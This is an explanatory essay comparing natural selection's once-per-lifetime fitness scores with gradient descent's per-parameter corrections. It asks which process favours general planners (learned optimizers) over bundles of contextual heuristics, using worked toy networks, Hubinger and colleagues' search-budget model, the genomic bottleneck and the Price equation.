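# Whole-organism selection, gradient credit assignment and the origin of general planners

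## Two ways of giving credit and two kinds of decision-maker

Natural selection and gradient descent both produce complicated working systems without anyone designing the parts. Natural selection made eyes, immune systems and brains out of inherited variation. Engineers use gradient descent to train almost all modern neural networks, including the ones behind chatbots. Each is an outer process, meaning one that shapes another system, and each accumulates small changes that improve a measure of success. They differ greatly in how much a single result shows about each part's contribution.

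Natural selection gives each animal roughly one score per lifetime, the number of descendants it leaves. That score applies to the whole animal, not to individual genes or neurons. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each of a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and repeats this with each batch of data. Natural selection has the less detailed signal, yet it produced at least one animal that can plan for almost anything. Some AI researchers suspect that the lack of detail is part of the reason. In their view, the more detailed signal of gradient descent tends to produce a large collection of habits, each specific to particular situations.

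### Three weights and one score

The essay *the selfish machine* restates the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary in their traits, offspring inherit those traits, and the traits affect survival and reproduction. Wherever all three hold, helpful traits become more common. Whole-organism selection produces improvement in this way, by scoring complete individuals and letting the better ones leave more copies.

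Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a system deserve to change, and how, after a good or bad result. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, a neuroscience paper, contrasts two kinds of teaching signal: a scalar, which is one number broadcast to every part, and a vector, which has a separate entry for each part. A network with three weights is enough to show what each one reveals. (A weight is a parameter that multiplies the signal passing along a connection.)

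Let the network have two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit computes h = a·x₁ + b·x₂, and the output is y = c·h. Set the inputs to 2 and −1 and the weights to a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 0.5. Then h is 3 − 1 = 2, and y is 1. Suppose the right answer was 2. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the classic statement of the method below, measured error as half the squared difference, which here gives E = ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5. (Their units also pass each sum through a curved function. Leaving it out keeps the arithmetic clean.)

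We first apply selection to it. We make eight copies, one for each combination of raising or lowering every weight by 0.1, and score each copy as a whole.

| a | b | c | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | down | up | 1.38 | 0.192 |
| up | up | up | 1.26 | 0.274 |
| down | down | up | 1.14 | 0.370 |
| down | up | up | 1.02 | 0.480 |
| up | down | down | 0.92 | 0.583 |
| up | up | down | 0.84 | 0.673 |
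| down | down | down | 0.76 | 0.769 |
| down | up | down | 0.68 | 0.871 |

The parent's error was 0.5, so the top four copies are improvements. The fourth would survive despite two harmful changes, since a should have gone up and b down. The sixth is worse than the parent, so its good change to a is lost. Whether a copy beats the parent depends entirely on c here, because the effect of c is much larger than those of a and b.

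One could instead change a single weight at a time. Raising only a gives an error of 0.405, raising only b gives 0.551, and raising only c gives 0.320. This shows each weight's effect separately but takes one extra run per weight. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* calls this the "twiddle" algorithm and compares it with changing every weight at once, where the other changes mask each weight's influence. The paper reports that the two methods learn at about the same rate per run of the network. Either method works for three weights, but one round of twiddling a billion weights takes a billion runs.

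Backpropagation gets all three answers from the original run plus one pass backwards through the network. The output was too low by 1, so the error changes at a rate of y − 2 = −1 as the output rises. The weight c multiplies h, which was 2, so the rate for c is −1 × 2 = −2. The hidden unit affects the output only through c, so the rate for h is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The weight a multiplies an input of 2, so its rate is −0.5 × 2 = −1, while b multiplies an input of −1, so its rate is +0.5. The rates for a, b and c form the gradient, (−1, 0.5, −2). A small rise in c would lower the error by about twice the rise, and a small fall in b would lower it by about half the fall. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each rate from the matching weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.6, 0.95 and 0.7, the output becomes 1.575, and the error drops from 0.5 to 0.09. For a single training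 case, the calculation contains no sampling noise, however large the network.

The eight copies contained the same information, spread across the population. The average error was 0.431 among copies with *a* raised and 0.623 among those with *a* lowered. Dividing the difference by 0.2, the distance between the raised and lowered values of *a*, gives −0.96. The same calculation gives 0.48 for *b* and −1.98 for *c*, and the three results together are almost exactly the gradient.

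*Direct From Darwin* (2026) argues that selection implicitly computes gradients of fitness. It draws on a law that the biologist Steven Frank derived, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, in which the change in a system is a force f towards improvement, scaled by a metric M, plus a bias b and noise ξ. Natural selection and gradient descent both fit this law, with different values for the four terms. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) goes further and counts gradient descent as a kind of selection on parameter values, though it grants the objection that the gradient biases the variation. So if sparse and dense credit build different kinds of mind, the reason can hardly be that only one of them moves towards improvement. The reason must be the noise, the resources required, or some other difference between evolution and training.

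### A rule for one maze, a procedure for any maze

One way to get out of a maze is to follow a fixed list of turns, such as left, left, right. This works only in that maze. A slightly more flexible solution ties each turn to a cue, such as turning left at a red door. This is a contextual heuristic, a learned rule that triggers in situations like those where it was reinforced, without comparing alternatives.

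The other solution is a search that marks every square one step from the start, then every square one step from those, and so on until the marks reach the exit. It then traces the route back. The same few lines of instructions work in every maze, whatever its size.

A system that solves mazes this way is a planner, because it predicts the results of possible action sequences and uses those predictions to choose among them. But it is a narrow planner. A general planner has machinery that works across many kinds of tasks and goals, including unfamiliar ones. For example, a person can plan both a journey and a lawsuit.

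*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. When an outer process (the "base optimizer") produces such a system, the system is a learned optimizer, for which the paper coined the term "mesa-optimizer". A planner that training or evolution produced is a learned optimizer that searches over courses of action.

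Their definition deliberately concerns internal structure rather than behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but only its designer did any searching. In tic-tac-toe, a program with a stored rule for each position and one that searches ahead can play identical perfect games, so an observer may be unable to tell them apart by their play.

Testing in new situations helps to separate the two, since the list of turns fails in the second maze, but it isn't conclusive. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, without predicting anything. Conversely, a planner with too little time to search may fail in a maze where a lucky habit succeeds. Proving that a system plans requires evidence about its internal computation, or at least tests that rule out the simpler explanations one by one. Many systems also mix the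 two. The strong chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss run a hand-written search guided by learned heuristics.

### The two claims

The first claim is that sparse selection favours general optimizers, with the human brain as the main example. Selection gives each animal one noisy score per lifetime, so it cannot build in a separate rule for every situation the animal will meet. To spread, a change has to help across most of a life, and machinery for working out what to do helps nearly everywhere.

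The second claim is that dense credit favours bundles of contextual heuristics. Gradient descent can correct each weight separately in each situation, so it can store an enormous number of narrow rules, with little pressure to replace them with one general procedure. Shard theory is the best-known version of this claim. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises it as the idea that values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. *inner search processes are not compute efficient* reaches a similar conclusion by considering computation. Search has a short description but takes a lot of computation to run, so the case for it is weaker when a program has a fixed amount of computation and training does not strongly reward short descriptions.

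Some writers hold parts of both views. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. It also offers a "wild guess" that Meta's 2024 language model Llama 3.1 405B was mostly a vast collection of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structures among them, but concedes that the models of August 2025 already seemed less shallow.

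Either claim could be true without the other. Gradient descent might build planners just as readily as evolution did. Evolution's own record also seems mixed. Plants have had the same sparse kind of score for as long as animals have, but Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as only carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance.

### Six differences inside one comparison

Evolution and gradient descent differ in at least six ways, any of which might explain a difference in what they produce.

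The most obvious difference is how often each process updates. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* calculates that if a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain goes through about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes for a single step. Ordinary network training has no such gap, because the outer process updates after every batch.

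The three weights illustrate a separate matter, which is whether the score applies to the whole or to the parts. An engineer can score whole copies of a network thousands of times a day. Evolution strategies do something like this, adding random noise to all the parameters and then moving the parameters towards the noisy copies that score better.

In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) pointed out that selection acts on the brain's architecture, starting state and learning rules, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the parameters that perform the task. The natural counterpart of gradient descent would then be learning within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like learning, answered that this is basically correct, though he noted that an opposing school, which includes Steven Pinker, gives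 lifetime learning a smaller role. If Byrnes is right, the human example is weaker evidence for the first claim than it looks, because evolution's rare scores shaped a learner, and an adult's planning took its final form under a far more frequent signal.

The description being edited can also be large or small. The human genome has 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes, and the If Anyone Builds It supplement estimates that natural selection takes in a handful of bits per generation. Llama's 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome. A genome is too small to list the connections of the brain it builds, a limit called the genomic bottleneck. Hubinger and colleagues call it an information funnel and expect it to favour search. The maze example suggests why, since a longer maze needs a longer list of turns but a procedure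 for solving any maze stays short. An outer process that rewards short descriptions might therefore find the general solver even if training never includes a second maze. But this argument is about compression, so it would apply equally to gradient descent on a small description and would not apply to selection that acts directly on weights.

A fifth difference is how often each part is used before a score arrives. A gene that affects brain development acts for years before the animal's offspring can all be counted, so the score averages over thousands of decisions. The gradient in the example came from one case. If the second input had been 0, the entry for b would also have been 0, and b would not have changed. Each case corrects only the weights that affected its output, which is one way a rule could end up tied to its context. But gradient descent also does some averaging, because it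 takes small steps and a weight that matters in many cases is corrected by all of them.

The variety of the environment matters whichever outer process is at work. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model. The outer process has P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. The environment contains N situations that each need their own policy. Building a learned optimizer that adds x bits of search in every situation costs f(x) bits. Each situation then receives

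(P − f(x))/N + x.

In an invented example, P is 1,000, and building a search that adds 10 bits in each situation uses 200 of it. With 10 situations, heuristics alone get 100 bits in each, while heuristics with search get 80 + 10 = 90, so heuristics alone do better. With 1,000 situations, the figures are 1 and 10.8, so search does better. The model rests on what its makers call "questionable simplifying assumptions", but its result is the same whether P comes from selection or from gradients. If a planner evolved in a varied world, that variety may explain its planning more than the sparseness of the score does.

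A dense gradient does not guarantee an informative score either. When a language model learns to predict text, every next word in the data supplies a new target. Under outcome reward, the model may write a solution thousands of words long and receive a single mark for the whole attempt, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, which carries at most one bit. As *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* observes, a learner cannot directly differentiate a reward that comes from an unknown environment, and has to try things out instead. The usual remedy is to differentiate the probability of the words the model happened to write. Backpropagation computes how each weight would change that probability, and the reward then multiplies all the results. Each of the billions of weights gets its own adjustment, but a bad step in a correct solution is reinforced along with the good ones, much as the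 harmful changes to a and b survived in the fourth copy.

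## Human evolution as the argument for sparse selection

The case for sparse selection starts from one example, human evolution. Natural selection gave human ancestors a single score per lifetime, and their descendants now plan harvests and moon landings. Nobody can rerun that history with a denser signal, so the argument also requires an explanation of why a sparse score would favour machinery for general planning. Writers have proposed several explanations, not all of which depend on sparseness. Hubinger and colleagues set out some of the main ones in 2019, but they called the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

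### How much search a varied world pays for

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search should help most in environments where situations are numerous and branch into further situations, as in chess and Go. A system that searches can work out a good action for its current situation, whereas a heuristic built in advance has to work in whatever situation turns up. If most situations are new, the outer process can't have prepared for them, and it can correct a bad rule only afterwards. They suggest that survival on the savanna also involved many branching situations.

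In their toy model, an outer process with P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, gives each of N situations (P − f(x))/N bits of tuned heuristics and x bits of search, where f(x) is the cost of building the search. The best amount of search is then

x* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no larger than P,

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression largest.

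One more bit of search adds 1 to the total in every situation. It also takes f′(x) bits away from tuning, so each situation loses f′(x)/N. If each extra bit of search takes more bits from tuning than the last, search should grow until f′(x) equals N. P doesn't appear in this condition and matters only as a ceiling, because the outer process can't use more bits than it has.

Suppose f(x) = x². Then f′(x) = 2x, and the best amount of search is N/2, or the square root of P if P is too small to allow N/2. With N = 100 situations, the best amount is 50 bits, which requires P to be at least 2,500.

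| Budget P | Situations N | Search, bits | Tuning, bits per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 100 situations, cutting the budget from 10,000 to 3,000 raises search's share of the total from 40% to 91%. The amount of search stays at 50 bits, and it falls to about 32 at a budget of 1,000. A weaker outer signal never adds search, but it can raise search's share by removing heuristics. More variety does add search. With a budget of 10,000, going from 20 situations to 200 raises it from 10 bits to 100. That uses the whole budget, so further variety can't add more.

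This is a problem for explanations of human planning that rely on the sparseness of evolution's score. In the model, gradient descent with a much larger P, working in the same world, would build at least as much search as evolution did and then add heuristics. Someone inspecting the resulting network might see mostly heuristics and overlook a planner as good as evolution's. P also counts total effort, so a slow process that runs for hundreds of millions of years need not have a small P.

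Sparseness can even work against search. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an optimizer may need a significant part of its machinery in place before it brings any benefit. An outer process that proceeds by small improvements would then struggle to reach it. The model can include this as a fixed requirement for any search at all, for example 2,000 bits on top of x². With 100 situations and a budget of 10,000, search is still slightly better, giving a total of 105 bits against 100 without it. With a budget of 2,500, the outer process could build 22 bits of search, but heuristics alone give 25, so it builds no search.

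The model also mostly ignores the computing power needed to run a search, although according to a footnote, limited computing power must put some maximum on x. The If Anyone Builds It supplement, by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calculates such a limit for one network. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about four serial operations in each, so it can perform at most about 500 serial steps for each token (a word or piece of a word). Any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text the network writes. A limit like that could keep a network's computations shallow regardless of how credit was assigned during training.

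### A brain from 750 megabytes

The genomic bottleneck distinguishes evolution from ordinary network training. If it forces evolution to compress the brain's structure, as Hubinger and colleagues argue, then a short search procedure has an advantage over a long list of behaviours.

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It holds 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, and picking out one of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. A genome that only listed the targets of connections would run out of space after about 160 million of them, and the brain has something like 100 trillion. Because of this genomic bottleneck, the genome has to contain rules for growth and learning that apply to huge numbers of connections at once.

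Yudkowsky and Soares use honesty as an example of this effect. Human ancestors benefited from looking trustworthy. One solution would have been a detailed guide to when each lie is safe, but that wouldn't have fitted into a handful of genes. A tendency to care about honesty for its own sake is much simpler, and it makes a person look honest in most situations that matter. Gradient descent has room for the detailed guide. According to the supplement, it can learn far more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection encodes in genes over a thousand generations.

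The genome's limited size is a good reason to doubt that evolution would produce an enormous collection of narrow innate rules, but a weaker reason to expect a planner. A short list of rules like "pull away from heat" fits in the genome as easily as a search procedure does. Compression favours search only when a short list would perform badly, and Hubinger and colleagues do restrict their argument to tasks that need a complex policy. So the genome's size explains why an animal that needs complicated behaviour would get it from a general procedure. It doesn't explain why some animals came to need such behaviour or how evolution found the procedure.

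The contrast with gradient descent is also a matter of degree. Engineers can add a penalty for complexity, a network's limited size restricts how complex its solutions can be, and Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. They add that a training process that chose a network's architecture, rather than its weights, might also have an information funnel. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, an incomplete draft essay, questions whether search is compact inside a network. It argues that search is short in a programming language because the language has loops, which a standard language model lacks within a single pass.

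A footnote in the If Anyone Builds It supplement proposes a further difference that has little to do with compression. Natural selection can try entirely different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters of an architecture that engineers have fixed. If the architecture has no good place for a planner, better credit assignment won't create one. By the same reasoning, choosing a suitable architecture would remove the disadvantage without making the signal any sparser.

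### A lifetime of use before the score

Timing is a better argument for sparse selection, since a random mutation acts for years before its overall effect on fitness is settled. Fiora Starlight, a commenter on LessWrong, argues that this rewards very general adaptations, because they add a little fitness each time the animal uses them. The brain's learning algorithm would benefit most. Gradient descent, in Starlight's view, tunes each weight to improve performance on each training example and then averages the results, so it misses changes that are less than ideal for every example but extremely valuable across a wide range of them. Starlight offered this as a tentative theory and said the formulation was unpolished.

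The number of uses can be very large. A cortical neuron that fires once every six and a half seconds on average fires about 240 million times in 50 years. The unfinished draft similarly contrasts genes, which cells use repeatedly, with weights, which a standard language model uses once per forward pass (one run from input to output).

Repeated use helps an outer process recognise a good change. Suppose a mutation helps in 51% of decisions and does equal harm in the other 49%. After one decision, the result is close to a coin toss. After 10,000 decisions, the mutation has on average helped 200 more times than it has harmed, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its advantage usually shows.

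But a batch of training examples provides the same kind of average. Developers commonly train large language models on batches of several million tokens, and each weight acts on every token. Each correction therefore averages over several million uses of the weight, which is fewer than 240 million but far more than one.

The figure of 240 million also doesn't measure how varied the uses are. A human heart beats nearly 2 billion times in 50 years, and selection has made it extremely dependable at one job. A neuron in the circuit that controls breathing can fire for a lifetime without contributing to a plan. Long use favours a planner only if the lifetime contains many different problems, so this argument depends on a varied environment, as the toy model does.

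In a lifetime, unlike in a batch of unrelated documents, earlier decisions affect later ones. An animal that eats its winter store in autumn goes hungry in January, and its number of offspring depends on both the meal and the hunger. When a language model predicts one document badly, the next document in the batch stays the same. A score that covers a long chain of consequences directly rewards giving something up now for a later benefit, which is much of what planning is for.

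This is the soundest part of the argument, but it is about how long an attempt runs before it is scored, not how the score is used to correct the learner. Rewarding a model for the outcome of a long solution has the same property, because an early step affects every later one. If a long chain of consequences is what favours planning, gradient descent with outcome reward should also push models towards it.

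### Evolution's other results

Plants are a problem for all of these mechanisms. An oak lives in a varied world, grows from a compact genome and uses its genes for decades while its acorns succeed or fail, yet it doesn't plan. Hubinger and colleagues explain that evolution has to spread its optimization across many situations, so the rules plants follow must be very simple. Animals with nervous systems do better because they can do some of the optimization themselves.

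The toy model doesn't explain why only the animals acquired search. With the same N and the same resources needed for search, the oak should have acquired it too. Perhaps a rooted body without neurons can do so little with the results of search that its maximum x is close to zero, or perhaps starting to search at all took too many resources. Both explanations depend on something other than the outer signal, which was equally sparse for oaks and animals.

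Having a nervous system wasn't enough to produce general planning either. Biologists have described more than a million animal species, and a number of them plan to some extent, but only humans plan across such a wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the patterns in 2024's language models were deeper than those of the Sphex wasp, known for its rigid routines, and perhaps comparable to a beaver's. If that's right, gradient descent had already built something deeper than many of evolution's products. They also write in the supplement that rerunning evolution from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results. That passage is about love and friendship, but a similar doubt applies to general planning.

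Genome size doesn't distinguish humans any better, since a mouse has nearly as many DNA bases as a person. A defender of the bottleneck argument could reply that the human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, so a similar amount of DNA has to specify far more brain. But then the tighter bottleneck is a result of the large brain, and the argument still doesn't explain why a large brain was worth growing.

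The human example is also subject to a selection effect. Only a species that can reason will ask how it came to reason, so it will always find at least one success, however rare such successes are. Counting the lineages that did not evolve reasoning helps, but even a complete count couldn't isolate the effect of sparse selection, because every lineage evolved under it and none evolved under dense credit. The nearest biological equivalent to dense credit is learning within a lifetime, but *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that the products of that learning disappear when each generation dies.

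The record is compatible with a more limited claim. Selection on lifetime reproductive success may have favoured general machinery over another narrow reflex in animals that already had brains and faced many different problems. Sparse selection would then be one contributor among several, and we can't tell from the human case how much it contributed.

### What averaging does to a single example's correction

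Gradient descent averages the corrections from all the examples in a batch, which people overlook when they complain that it learns from single examples. Suppose that, in a batch of 100, each example's correction would raise a shared weight by 1 and its own private weight, which affects no other example, by 2. The average correction is 1 for the shared weight and 2/100, or 0.02, for each private weight. The shared weight therefore moves 50 times as far, even though each example's correction to its private weight was larger. If half the corrections would raise some other weight and half would lower it by the same amount, that weight wouldn't move.

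Neural networks can memorise random data, so it isn't obvious why they do well on new cases when they train on real data. In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) hypothesised that they do so because similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce each other. Training therefore favours changes that help many examples at once, where such changes exist.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a way to measure this agreement. Let g be the average gradient and g_z the gradient for example z. If each example could take a small step of size η down its own gradient, the average error would fall by about η times the average of ‖g_z‖², the squared length of the separate gradients. Real training takes one common step, which lowers the average error by about η‖g‖². Coherence is the ratio between the two:

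coherence = ‖g‖² / average of ‖g_z‖².

Coherence equals 1 when all the gradients are identical. In the batch of 100, each example's gradient has a squared length of 1² + 2² = 5. The average gradient has a squared length of 1² + 100 × 0.02² = 1.04, so the coherence is 1.04/5, or about 0.21. Without the shared weight, it would be 0.04/4 = 0.01, which is one divided by the number of examples.

Those private corrections are small, but they add up over many passes. Once the shared weight captures the common rule, its gradient shrinks while the private corrections continue. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reports a similar effect in trained networks, where a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the overall gradient after the network classifies the ordinary ones correctly. Gradient descent can learn a common rule first and then store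 the exceptions.

Later experiments gave the hypothesis some support. Zielinski and colleagues (2020) built training methods that suppress weak directions, which are changes that few training examples share. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) reports that these methods dramatically reduced the gap between training and test performance, even when many of the training labels were wrong. The hypothesis predicts this result, because a network can do little with a wrong label except memorize it. But Chatterjee and Zielinski (2020) studied the connection between gradient alignment and generalization more closely and concluded that it "is complicated".

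These results undermine the strong form of the single-example argument. A change that helps slightly on every example has a gradient that points the same way every time, so it accumulates. A change that hurts some examples but helps others more also accumulates, because the gradients are averaged. Gradient descent does miss a change that brings no benefit on any example until much of it is in place. A lucky mutation might make such a change in one jump, but the advantage would then come from the mutation's size and randomness rather than from the long wait for a score.

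A widely shared heuristic can close the gap between training and test scores without any planning, because the test examples are much like the training ones. Shared heuristics may even reduce the need for search. The toy model assumes that every situation needs its own policy. Suppose instead that a tenth of the tuning goes into rules that work in all 100 situations, and the rest is divided among the situations as before. Each bit of tuning then adds 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 bits to every situation, instead of 0.01. With f(x) = x² and a budget of 10,000, the best amount of search drops from 50 bits to about 4.6. Averaging across examples can therefore make what gradient descent learns more general while making a planner less worthwhile.

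### Many weights at once

Gradient descent also has an advantage over selection when several parts must develop together. Each entry in the gradient assumes that the other weights stay fixed, but training then changes all the weights together and recalculates the gradient, so the next correction to each weight takes account of the changes to the others. The unfinished draft denies this advantage, describing gradient descent as improving each parameter separately, so that only a coincidence would produce interdependent parts.

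A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose its output is a × b, the target is 1, and both weights start at 0.1, so the output is 0.01. Changing either weight has little effect on the output while the other is small. With the squared error used by Rumelhart and colleagues and a step size of 0.5, the first step raises both weights to about 0.15 and the output to 0.022. As each weight grows, the gradient for the other grows too. Over the next six steps, the output rises to 0.05, 0.11, 0.23, 0.43, 0.71 and 0.93. With billions of weights, the same process can strengthen many dependent parts simultaneously. This could let gradient descent build complicated algorithms, including planners, that would be hard for selection to assemble one mutation at a time.

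The example fails if both weights start at exactly zero. Changing one weight then has no effect while the other stays at zero, so both gradients are zero and training never begins. A mutation that altered only one weight would do nothing either. But a single mutation can affect many parts of a body, and one that raised both weights would improve the output immediately. A gene active throughout the developing brain could alter millions of connections in this way. However, geneticists can often predict the joint effect of two variants quite well by adding their separate effects, which suggests that much of the variation evolution selects from also consists of changes that help independently.

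## How selection on whole organisms credits single genes

When the effects of genes roughly add up, natural selection can make a helpful gene variant more common and a harmful one rarer, even when many animals carry both. Each animal gets only one score per lifetime, and nothing measures either variant separately. Selection can still separate their effects because each variant ends up in many different bodies.

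### One variant in many bodies

Suppose a variant called A raises its carriers' expected number of offspring by 1%, from 2 to 2.02. Any one carrier's family size also depends on thousands of other genes and on weather, disease and luck, so it is almost no evidence of A's effect. If family sizes have a standard deviation of 2, comparing 80,000 carriers with 80,000 non-carriers would show a difference of about 0.02, give or take 0.01, which is barely enough to detect the effect. Selection doesn't require anyone to make this comparison, because carriers leave slightly more copies of A on average, which tends to make A more common in the next generation.

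The comparison is fair only if carriers and non-carriers have otherwise similar genes. Recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction, makes this roughly true. Suppose A first appears in an animal with a rare harmful variant, B, which lowers the number of offspring by 3%. In a species that only clones itself, the animal's descendants inherit both variants, and both die out. In a sexual species with A and B on different chromosomes, each copy of A has an even chance of being inherited without B in every generation. After ten generations, only about one copy in 1,000 has stayed with B throughout. The rest have passed through many bodies, and their success reflects A's average effect.

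The Price equation describes this averaging exactly. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from it to derive the law of change given earlier. The equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ).

Here θ is an individual's trait, θ̄ is its population average, and w is relative fitness, an individual's reproductive success divided by the average. The covariance Cov(w, θ) is positive if individuals with more of the trait reproduce more. The other term is the fitness-weighted average of changes between parent and offspring, such as mutations.

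For a gene variant, let θ be 1 in carriers and 0 in everyone else, so that the average is the variant's frequency, p. If parents pass the gene on unchanged, the second term is zero. The covariance equals the variance of the trait, p(1 − p), times the slope of fitness on the trait, which is about s, the variant's proportional advantage. So

Δp ≈ s·p(1 − p).

With s = 0.01, a variant at 1% rises to about 1.01% in one generation, and a variant at 50% rises to 50.25%. A variant spreads fastest at 50% because the population then has the most variation to select from.

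The rule is simpler in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). In haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, carriers multiply 1 + s times as fast as non-carriers. The odds therefore grow by a factor of 1 + s per generation, and their logarithm rises by ln(1 + s), or about s. When p rises from 1% to 99%, the odds grow from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, whose natural logarithm is 9.19. With s = 0.01, that takes about 920 generations.

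This is slow, but selection can work on many genes in parallel. Suppose 1,000 variants of separate genes each have s = 0.01 and start at 1%. In a very large population with thorough mixing, they all spread in the same 920 generations, whereas spreading one after another would take 920,000. When all 1,000 have reached 50%, individual fitness has a standard deviation of only about 16%, so modest differences in family size are enough to assign credit to every gene at once.

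### Chance, neighbours and partners

The log-odds rule leaves out luck. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, give the example of a forest fire that kills the deer with a new ability to digest grass. A new variant starts as a single copy, and with an advantage of s = 0.01 it has only about a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population. If it reaches 100 copies in a population of 10,000, its chance rises to about 86%. Biologists call random changes in a variant's frequency "drift". As a rule of thumb, drift dominates when the population size times s is well below 1. In a population of 10,000, an advantage much smaller than 0.01% therefore has almost no influence on whether a variant spreads.

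Genes on the same chromosome also don't mix freely. In humans, recombination separates two sites 1,000 DNA letters apart only about once in 100,000 transmissions from parent to child. Over 920 generations, about 99% of copies of the pair stay together.

With several traits, the first term of the Price equation becomes Mf, where f lists each trait's effect on fitness and M contains the traits' variances and covariances. Suppose variant A raises fitness by 1%, variant C lowers it by 0.5%, and each is present in half the population, giving each a variance of 0.25. If they occur independently, C's frequency falls by 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.00125, or 0.125 percentage points. If they are close together and have a covariance of 0.2, C's frequency rises by 0.2 × 0.01 − 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.00075, or 0.075 percentage points, because C often occurs with A.

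Interactions between genes cause a different problem. Suppose variant A raises fitness by 3% in animals that have variant P and lowers it by 1% in the rest. If half the population has P, A's average effect is +1%, and it spreads. If only a tenth has P, the average effect is −0.6%, and A tends to disappear, even though it helps animals that have P.

A network has a single set of weights, so each weight always acts alongside the same other weights, and gradient descent can strengthen a good pair, as in the earlier two-weight example. In a sexual population, recombination keeps breaking up good pairs of genes. This makes the separate effects of genes easier to credit but particular combinations harder to keep.

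### Mutation and selection as a noisy gradient

In a very simple model of selection, the average surviving change to a genome points along the fitness gradient. The genome is a list of numbers, and each parent competes with a copy that has a tiny random change, equally likely to point in any direction. The fitter of the two is more likely to survive. For a tiny change, the difference in fitness depends only on how far the change points along the gradient. Changes in that direction therefore survive a little more often than opposite changes, while the parts perpendicular to the gradient cancel out on average.

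The model assumes that fitness stays fixed, that the genome varies continuously and keeps its length, and that mutations have no preferred direction. It also treats mutations one at a time. Recombination can be included if the population mixes fully and each mutation's effect is too small to influence the others' chances of spreading. None of these conditions holds exactly in nature.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for neural networks. Their procedure adds a small random number to every parameter and scores the changed network as a whole. It always keeps a change that leaves the error no higher, and it keeps a worse one with a probability that falls as the error rises. In the limit of small mutations, the parameters x follow

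dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U + noise,

where U is the error, ∇U is its gradient, σ is the typical size of a mutation, and β is how strictly the procedure rejects worse networks. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. It needs no population, only one network and its altered copy.

Whitelam and colleagues then compared the two methods in simulations, using the strictest rule, which rejects every change that raises the error. They trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs came close to it. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. With a more permissive rule, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average still approximately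 matched it.

Kucharavy and colleagues used a population genetics model that assumes haploid organisms, strong selection and mutations so rare that each one spreads or dies out before another can interfere. Their algorithm tries random changes separately and keeps the best one instead of averaging them. On a smooth error surface, the best change approaches a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training on random batches, as the number of trials goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero.

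The more parameters a network has, the more random trials it takes to find a direction close to the gradient. The chance that a random direction falls within 30 degrees of the gradient is about 1 in 15 with three parameters, 1 in 3,500 with ten and about 1 in 10³¹ with 100. Yet Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits using only 20 trials per step. Its accuracy passed 60% after 800 steps, compared with 10% for guessing. This is possible because a change only has to point somewhat downhill to reduce the error, and about half of all random directions do so at the start of training.

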